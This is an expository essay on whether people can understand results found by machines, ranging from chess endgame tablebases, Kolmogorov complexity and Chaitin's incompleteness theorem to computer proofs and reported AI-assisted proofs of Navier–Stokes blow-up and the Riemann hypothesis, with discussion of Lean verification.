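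Researchers have also tried machine learning. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan wrote a program that learned to classify positions with a rook against a knight using decision trees, which are branching series of questions. The trees were accurate, but chess players found them very hard to understand. So a rule can be much smaller than the table it replaces and still be of little use to a person. In 2009 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko had a human expert explain particular positions to a learning program, and obtained instructions that a student could use to checkmate with a bishop and a knight. That ending takes at most 33 moves, and good players already knew how to win it.

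A winning method need not reproduce the best moves in the table. Beginners learn to mate with a rook by driving the enemy king to the edge, and they often take longer than the 16 moves that perfect play requires. There might also be a slow but simple way to win the 549-move ending. Haworth's survey of the record lines is somewhat encouraging. In about 71% of moves, only one choice was best by the measure in use, but others would have kept the same result. This figure overstates White's freedom because it includes the losing side, whose moves cannot change the result. And a player who does not know which positions are closer to mate can easily keep making safe moves without ever reaching mate.

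### The table has no insight either

The table gives a result and a distance for each position, but neither it nor the program that reads it contains a reason for any move. If we ask why White's king must go to a certain square on move 300, the only answer available is that every other move takes longer. The long endings therefore do not show a machine understanding something that people cannot. AlphaZero is different, because researchers found ideas in its network that they could teach to grandmasters.

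Strong chess engines do not seem to grasp these wins either. Silver describes a position from a 1998 youth championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves, but only by starting with one particular rook move. A strong engine with access to the six-piece tables chose that move after about a minute on a laptop. But it rated Black's position as only slightly better, which suggests that it had not found the win.

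### A rule may still exist

Nobody has found a rule for the longest endings or shown that none exists. Very few people have looked hard. The wins have almost no practical value, because under the usual rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. For more than a century, people believed that a knight could draw against two bishops, until the table showed otherwise.

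The tables contain a good deal of regularity, as their compressed size shows. The Syzygy files use about a third of a bit for each seven-piece position, while even a bare record of win, draw or loss would take about 1.6 bits without compression. Some of the saving comes from omitting results that a program can quickly recompute, and the files still hold more than a thousand times as much data as a person could read as text in fifty years. The program that generates the tables is far shorter, but anyone using it as an explanation would have to carry out the entire calculation.

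A small program that won these endings without a table and with little search would be better evidence that a rule exists. People could then study the program to see whether they could learn its rule, or whether the rule was like Quinlan's decision trees, accurate but too complicated to follow. If every attempt to write such a program failed, that would be some evidence against a rule, but only a mathematical proof could establish that none exists.

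## Can a true result have no short explanation?

Nobody has shown that the 549-move chess win has no short explanation, but mathematicians have proved that some objects have no short description. The proofs use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed this measure independently in the 1960s.

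### Most objects have no short description

A computer can store any text, picture or table as a string of bits, so it is enough to define the measure for strings. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, writes it as

C(x) = min{|y| : U(y) = x},

where x is the string, U is a program that turns compressed files back into the originals, and |y| is the length of the compressed file y in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The choice of U matters little for long strings. Kolmogorov showed that some U does as well as any rival decompressor, give or take a fixed number of bits, because the compressed file can begin with a copy of the rival.

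A simple count shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Take all the strings of 100 bits. A program that shortens one of them by ten bits or more can have at most 90 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁰ = 2⁹¹ − 1.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2⁹¹ programs of 90 bits or less, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 512 of these strings have a description at least ten bits shorter than themselves. The same limit holds for strings of any length. For a saving of twenty bits, the share falls below 1 in 524,288. Shen uses an exercise to show that, for the same reason, no software can shrink every long file by a tenth without losing data.

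If coin tosses decided who wins from each of a game's million positions, almost certainly no rule much shorter than the full list of results would reproduce that list, because lists with a short rule are extremely rare. Any player, even a superintelligence, would have to memorise the results.

People seldom study lists chosen this way, however. The count describes typical objects, and the problems that interest people are not typical. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, and they determine the result of every position.

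### A description is not yet a reason

Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* defines Kolmogorov complexity as the size of the smallest program that produces a given output, "no matter how slow". By this measure even the largest endgame tablebase is simple, because a short program can generate it. Running that program takes an enormous amount of computation, so a brute fact can still have a very short description.

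The measure is also of little use for a single yes-or-no fact. "White wins" takes one bit to record, and a one-line program can print it without containing any reason why it is true. A program that prints a long list of such facts can be short only if it uses some pattern in them.

People can also understand a good deal about something that nobody can compress. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin's idea of an acceptable description is too restricted for science. For example, no short file could record where every molecule of air in a room is, but physicists understand very well why the air presses evenly on the walls, and their explanation leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules.

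### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

People who search for a short description and fail may have missed one. Chaitin found in the early 1970s that it is often impossible to prove that none exists. His theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number c such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c.

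To see why, consider a program with these instructions:

1. Go through every possible proof in the system, starting with the shortest.
2. Stop at the first proof that some particular string x has complexity greater than one million.
3. Print x.

The program has to contain the axioms, the rules of inference and the number one million. Suppose that this takes 50,000 bits. If the search ever succeeds, this program will print a string that the system has proved needs more than a million bits, so the system has proved something false. It can also prove the opposite by recording each step of the program's run, so it is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, and the search never ends. Changing one million to one billion would lengthen the program by only about ten bits, so a consistent system cannot prove the higher bound either.

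The argument is a rigorous variant of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase has only eleven words, yet it seems to define the number.

Shen estimates that c is roughly 100,000 bits in most natural systems. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits, the chance that the string has a complexity of 100,000 or less is below 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹,⁹⁹⁹. Yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that its complexity is above 100,000.

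If a string does have a short description, that is easier to prove. Anyone who finds a short program for the string can run it and show that it produces the string. Mathematicians can also prove that nearly all long strings have no short description, but they cannot prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than the limit.

Chaitin's proof assumes nothing about human minds, so it covers any machine, including a superintelligence, that works from a fixed program and never makes a false claim of this kind. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a version in which the limit is no higher than the complexity of the formal system plus a constant. A machine with a far longer program might have a far higher limit, and could perhaps certify some strings that human mathematics cannot, but it could not certify any string above its own limit.

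### Facts that are "true for no reason"

Chaitin drew a more controversial conclusion from a number he named Ω. Suppose a computer reads a program one bit at a time, and a coin toss decides each bit. Ω is the probability that the program eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p that halts, and |p| is its length in bits. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. In a toy language with just two halting programs, one of 1 bit and one of 3 bits, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, which is 0.101 in binary.

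For a real programming language, the first N bits of Ω would reveal which programs of up to N bits halt. You would run all programs side by side and, whenever a program p halted, add 2^(−|p|) to a total, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Once the total reached the value given by those N bits, no other program of N bits or fewer could halt, because its contribution would push the total above Ω. This would settle many famous problems. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers halts only if the conjecture is false.

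Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs halt, so no program can compute Ω to any desired accuracy. The first N bits of Ω have no description much shorter than N bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that a formal system can determine at most as many bits of Ω as its own complexity, plus a constant. Adding axioms makes the system more complex but does not remove the limit.

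In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin concluded that some mathematical facts are true "for no reason" and "by accident". He argued in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that the reason for a mathematical truth is its proof, and that an explanation must be simpler than what it explains. The bits of Ω do not follow from anything simpler than themselves, so he held that they violate Leibniz's principle that everything true is true for a reason. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* goes further, saying that nobody can understand these facts because nothing can compress them. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin wrote more carefully that they have "no reason simpler than they are".

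The philosopher Panu Raatikainen rejects this conclusion in *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable* (2001). He replies that each bit is 0 or 1 depending on whether certain computing machines halt, and "that is the reason". He also disputes Chaitin's broader claim that axioms cannot yield results more complex than themselves. The axioms of set theory are short, yet they suffice for all known mathematics. An enormous list of axioms, each stating that a particular number is smaller than its successor, would be very complex and prove almost nothing.

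The broader claim has easy counterexamples. The short axiom that x < x + 1 for every x implies that a particular number with a million random digits is smaller than its successor, and that theorem is far more complex than the axiom. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) describes how Chaitin retreated to the narrower claim that axioms cannot prove a specific object to be much more complex than the axioms themselves. As the paper points out, this only restates his incompleteness theorem.

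The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a reason for the bits of Ω. Raatikainen is right that the bits are not accidental, since the programming language determines all of them. But someone who learns that the thousandth bit depends on which programs halt is hardly closer to knowing its value, and could not say how it would change in a slightly different language. By the test for understanding, a long run of these bits has no usable explanation for anyone. Even an exhaustive calculation would not establish the bits, because some programs run forever and no general method identifies all of them.

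These facts about Ω are strange things to want, and Chaitin himself wrote that he did not know why anyone would try to prove them. A winning move or a working engine is different because it has to achieve something. Ω is good evidence that some mathematical facts are beyond explanation, but it gives little evidence about whether any useful solutions are.

### How a stronger system can shorten a proof

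A proof that is hopelessly long in one formal system may be short in another. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem to this effect in 1936, now known as his speed-up theorem. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a formal system for whole numbers, and a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Consider the sentence:

"This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

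The sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the sentence had such a proof, checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would also prove the sentence false, which would be a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence, by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. But that proof must have at least a googolplex symbols, because a shorter one would make the sentence false.

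The argument in the previous paragraph takes only a few lines because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. In a stronger system that includes this assumption, the argument can be written as a formal proof of manageable length. Anyone who follows the argument understands why the sentence is true, even though its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is too long for any physical object to hold.

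A stronger set of axioms can shorten some proofs by a factor far greater than any number people use in practice, but one has to trust the new axioms. In Kolmogorov's theory, by contrast, switching to a better programming language saves at most a fixed number of bits.

New definitions also shorten proofs, even when the axioms stay the same. Place notation is the simplest example. The basic language of arithmetic expresses one million by applying "the next number after" to zero a million times, but decimal notation needs only seven digits. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measures this effect in MathLib, a large mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean, which is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The study repeatedly replaces terms with their definitions until only primitive terms remain. The longest entry grows to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive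 terms. The expanded length roughly doubles with each level of definitions, while the length that people write stays about the same.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI systems will depend on such compression too, because even at a billion times human speed they could not work through a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A person can read roughly 2.2 billion words in fifty years, so a reader a billion times faster would read about 2 × 10¹⁸ in the same time, a negligible part of such a proof.

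A proof's length, even 200 terabytes, therefore does not show that the result has no short explanation. The result may have no short explanation in the concepts mathematicians use now, but have one in concepts introduced later. A superintelligence might find those concepts first. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on whether people could then learn them.

### No efficient rule for chess on every board

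The pile of counters in the previous section has a rule that takes a single division, whatever the pile's size. Chess has no such rule for boards of every size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows, is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under Japanese rules for repeated captures.

EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^(nᵏ) steps, where n is the size of the problem and k is some fixed number. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it takes at most nᵏ steps. When n is 100, for example, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

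"Complete" means that every problem in the class translates efficiently into a question about chess. For each such problem, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to build a position on a large board from which White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. An efficient method for deciding who wins at chess would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME efficiently.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems in EXPTIME have no efficient solution. The argument uses a program D that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. If the run does not finish, D answers no. D's problem belongs to EXPTIME. If some efficient program always agreed with D, we could give D that program's text, with enough blank lines added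 for the run to finish within 2ⁿ steps. D would then give the opposite of the program's answer on that text, so the two would disagree. Therefore no efficient program solves D's problem, and none can decide every chess position either.

The result holds for any program that runs on an ordinary computer, however intelligent it is. No efficient rule gives perfect play from every position on every board. Any efficient rule for deciding who wins must fail on infinitely many positions, because if it failed on only a finite number, a programmer could fix it by adding a list of exceptions.

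The theorem allows for a short rule. Working backwards from checkmate is a short method that solves every position on every board, but it takes far too many steps. The theorem also concerns the worst cases. Its proof uses artificial positions that imitate the workings of a computer, and an efficient rule might still handle nearly every position players meet.

### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

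The result about chess does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI claimed to have disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every method for solving a problem called 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables.

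Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI published a method which takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic then published a paper of its own. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI planned to have Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams verify it.

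*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as refuted, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that recent preprints "claim to refute" it. The saving is small in any case. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold, in slightly weaker form, under a 1990 hypothesis that assumes less.

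None of this affects the time hierarchy theorem, which is proved without relying on a conjecture. For 27 years, researchers assumed that 3-SAT had no method of this kind, mainly because nobody had found one, and they built a large body of work on that assumption. People's failure to find a rule for the long chess endings is even weaker evidence that no rule exists, since far fewer people have tried.

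### Why the ordinary chessboard is a separate case

The EXPTIME results describe how the work grows as the board gets larger, so they imply nothing about a board of one fixed size. Chess on 64 squares has a finite number of positions, so in principle a program could look up the result of any position in one enormous table, in bounded time. No computer could store the table, but that limit doesn't count in complexity theory when the board size is fixed.

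Ordinary chess might therefore have a compact set of rules for perfect play, even though chess on larger and larger boards has no efficient one. Or it might have no rule that a person could use. Fraenkel, Lichtenstein and Robson's proofs are consistent with both possibilities, for ordinary chess and for Go on its usual 19 by 19 board.

If the long endings have no usable rule, someone could in principle prove it. Chaitin's theorem does not prevent such a proof, because a usable rule must be quick as well as short. Someone could test every program of up to 1,000 bits, about two lines of plain text, against the endgame tablebase to see whether any always wins from the winning positions. Limiting the number of steps allowed for each move would ensure that every test ended within a known number of steps. But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such programs, so a practical proof would have to eliminate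 vast numbers of them at once, and nobody has found a way to do that.

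## Can people understand the theorems that machines have proved?

The results in an endgame tablebase are found by checking every case. Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a similar kind of proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours.

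Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the one with the fewest countries. No country on it can have three neighbours or fewer. If one did, we could remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put it back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. A somewhat longer argument rules out four neighbours. Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, so only the case of five remains. Alfred Kempe published an argument for that case in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

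Appel and Haken replaced Kempe's argument with a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries. They showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours showing that it could not contain any. A person who follows the case of three neighbours understands the strategy but does not learn why it works for every arrangement on the list. There may be no reason beyond the individual checks. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof with 633 arrangements, still far too many to do by hand.

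### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go over all of it and see that it is correct. Nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's argument for the four-color theorem. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem relied on the machine much as a physicist relies on an instrument, and Tymoczko concluded that they had changed what they meant by a proof.

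Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to report that some of his proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. Other Martians can reconstruct some of these proofs but not others. They trust Simon so much that they accept all his results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though he granted that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

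The philosopher Paul Teller replied a year later that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be a proof. On either view, surveying is a way of checking a proof, and it does not guarantee understanding. It does not guarantee truth either, since Kempe's argument was short enough for anyone to survey and was still wrong.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

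A problem about right-angled triangles led to a far longer proof by cases. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Suppose you colour each whole number from 1 upwards red or blue, and try to avoid a triple that is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that you can do this up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

A computer can confirm in a moment that 7,824 is possible by checking a successful colouring. Proving that 7,825 is impossible requires ruling out about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used symmetries and logical shortcuts to reduce these to fewer than a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in about two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes. At six bytes a word, a person would need about 15,000 lifetimes to read it, even at the generous limit of 2.2 billion words a lifetime.

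People can explain a little of this result. The number 7,825 is the longest side of seven triples, including

625² + 7,800² = 7,825² and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825².

If 625 and 7,800 are both red, 7,825 has to be blue, and if 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, 7,825 has to be red. The theorem amounts to the claim that every successful colouring up to 7,824 makes at least one of the seven pairs of shorter sides entirely red and another entirely blue, which leaves no colour for 7,825. But nobody has given any reason why every colouring does this except the calculation itself.

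By the test for understanding, the 200-terabyte proof provides almost none, because it would not help anyone work out what happens with three colours or predict the answer for a slightly different equation. The theorem is one of the better candidates for a brute fact in mathematics, although new concepts might still shorten its proof, as they have shortened others.

### OpenAI's proof about fluids

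In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs of a different kind, which are not long lists of cases and which people might hope to read. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can stop being smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

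On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a flow that breaks down. The flow is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. The result is for the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force pushes the fluid. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is very roughly 45 lifetimes of reading. The resulting paper is 166 pages long.

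Mathematicians who tried to read those pages complained. James Maynard of Oxford, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University objected that the paper did not separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea led to another. He thought the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

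These are complaints about bad exposition, which an editor could in principle fix. There is also good reason to think that people can understand the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had been working towards a similar result with the help of AI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster admitted that his paper with Alpöge was rushed, but said that its introduction contained all the key ideas.

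OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and most mathematicians trusted the result because the code passed Lean's check. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the original paper. Its authors also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a program halts, which no program can do for all programs.

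The mismatch probably does not cast doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge believes the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the mismatch matters for understanding, because a mathematician could spend months mastering the 166 pages and learn an argument that no machine had checked, without ever reading the one that Lean had.

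### What Lean certifies

Lean's central component is its kernel, a small program that checks every step of a formal proof against a few logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Nobody has to trust the AI that found a proof, because a much simpler program, which works in an entirely different way, can check every step.

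People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posed about any Lean proof from an AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
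4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question matters because Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code counts 2 and every odd number as prime. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial fact, and a careless reader would think the conjecture had been proved. Software can help with the other three questions, but a person has to understand the definitions to answer the first.

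A proof can pass on all four counts and still be useless to a reader. The length of the code also doesn't show how hard the argument is to understand. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The translation took 11 days and 13 million lines, though specialists have understood Wiles's proof since the 1990s.

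### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at the negative even integers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

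Those zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected distribution. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

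On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published the proof only as Lean code, which contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof himself. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his sketch of them, based on a machine's summary, "might make zero sense". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, calling it "frankly completely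 outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

Checking the proof took about a day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files, listed the axioms that the theorems depend on, and rechecked every file with Lean's kernel. He then ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems use. He found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof. They confirmed that it establishes the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in the library, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the definitions to suit themselves.

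The widely repeated claim that a written version of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages is wrong. The figure comes from Alpöge's note, and Techno-Science (2026) reports that on 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) both repeat it as fact. Even 250,000 pages of ordinary prose would take less than two and a half years to read at the reading rate used for the lifetime limit. The 17 million lines, at ten words a line, would take about four years. A person could read either in a lifetime, but not the 200 terabytes of the Pythagorean triples proof.

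On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. The version meant for readers has about 300,000 lines, and a compact version has about 76,000. By the next day Rubinstein had checked the compact version with six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

### How the argument goes

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the proof, divides the argument into 14 components. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving one inequality about prime numbers, and the rest of the proof shows that the hypothesis follows from it.

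The second part is fairly easy to describe. Take a quantity G(x) that measures how far the primes up to x depart from their expected distribution. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to it, and if the zero has real part β, the height of that wave grows like x^β. The inequality says that, for suitable combinations of such quantities,

G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout certain long stretches of numbers, where ε can be as small as one likes. A zero with β greater than 1/2 would produce a wave that eventually rises above this ceiling, so there is no such zero. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2, so none can have β below 1/2 either.

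The inequality itself is much harder. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where one counts points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most ten points. Stepanov used calculus to arrange the repeated zeros, which does not work for whole numbers.

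Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain be about √X steps long, where X is the size of the sum over primes that they wanted to bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. In its simplest form, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so showing that it is smaller than 1,000 proves that it is zero.

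### How much people understood by December

Mathematicians began writing accounts of the proof within a day. By early December there were many, nearly all written with a lot of help from AI.

| Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | about 17 million lines | complete, machine-checked |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 lines | complete, machine-checked |
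| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 lines | complete, machine-checked |
| Rubinstein's account | 265 pages | rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | no full independent human review |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | no full independent human review |
| Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | assumes the main inequality |

The shortest of these, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, covers only the easier part. Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published the six-page paper on 2 December. According to MeteoWeb, she proves that the hypothesis is true if a certain weighted sum over primes, sampled only at fourth powers, stays below a given bound. The paper is evidence that people understand the last stage of the argument, but the new ideas are in the inequality, which she assumes without proof.

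Rubinstein analyzes the inequality further. He reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, works through the simplest case in full, and lists what remains to be written. His account doesn't completely prove any of the thirteen. The Lean code proves the missing steps, so they are not in doubt, but a reader who wants to know why they are true still has to work through the code.

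A team at the University of Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević tried to understand the whole proof. In *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, an interview with the Croatian education site Srednja.hr, he said that the accounts from the first day covered only a superficial 15 to 20% of it. The main technical idea, the construction of the "theta tower", was buried deep in the proof, he said, and his team had to uncover it layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on this for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. The team also found that some key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, which the code does not credit.

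Slijepčević said that mathematicians now understand the key elements well, and that a professional could read and check the entire proof, though this would probably take several years. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands it, and notes that no journal had published a complete human-readable account. Both views can be true, because if a full reading takes years, nobody could have finished one in two or three weeks. Slijepčević was also describing his own team's work, and a team that guides machines through a proof may learn its structure without being able to explain why each part is there.

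Root.cz reports that on 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced a version of the method for a wider family of zeta functions. This version relies on three results that it takes from the literature without formal proof. Adapting a solution to a new problem is part of the test for understanding, but a machine may have done the adapting here. The extension would show human understanding only if someone could explain why the method works for these functions and where it would fail.

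### Did Claude find the proof as Deep Blue found its moves?

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the proof came more from search than from insight. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares it with the play of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. He argues that every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. A machine that has read the literature of every field can search more of that tree than any specialist.

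He supports this with a map of five proofs in Lean, three by humans and two by AI, which assigns each step to one of 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has the highest figures of the five: its steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software made the map automatically, largely from the names of files and results. Five proofs are also too few to show a general difference between humans and machines, especially when they prove such different theorems.

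The argument does seem broad, whatever the exact numbers. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people know all of those subjects, so the argument is hard for any one person to follow. A group of specialists could cover them, but they would still have to explain to one another how the parts fit together.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker when applied to whether people can understand the result. A chess move may be strong only because of thousands of variations, and understanding the full reason requires examining them. In mathematics, a search can try a million dead ends and still end in a single argument, which is all a reader needs. OpenAI's agents produced some 45 lifetimes of text on the way to 166 pages. We can therefore infer little from how a machine found a proof about whether the proof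 has a short explanation.

Alpöge also guided the work he did with Claude, so "blind search" describes it poorly. He had thought about the problem since he was a student, chose Stepanov's proof as the model, and spent six weeks steering Claude towards a counterpart for whole numbers. The finished argument has a strategy that people can state and uses general principles to treat infinitely many numbers at once. In these respects it resembles Wiles's proof much more than it resembles the calculation for 7,825.

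### Was the length mostly waste?

Another explanation for the 17 million lines is that Claude wrote far more than it needed to. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, refers to "a lot of unnecessary fluff", and Techno-Science reports that Alpöge acknowledged many unnecessary developments in the code. Sernau's compact edition took only five days to produce and proves the same five theorems in less than 0.5% of the original length.

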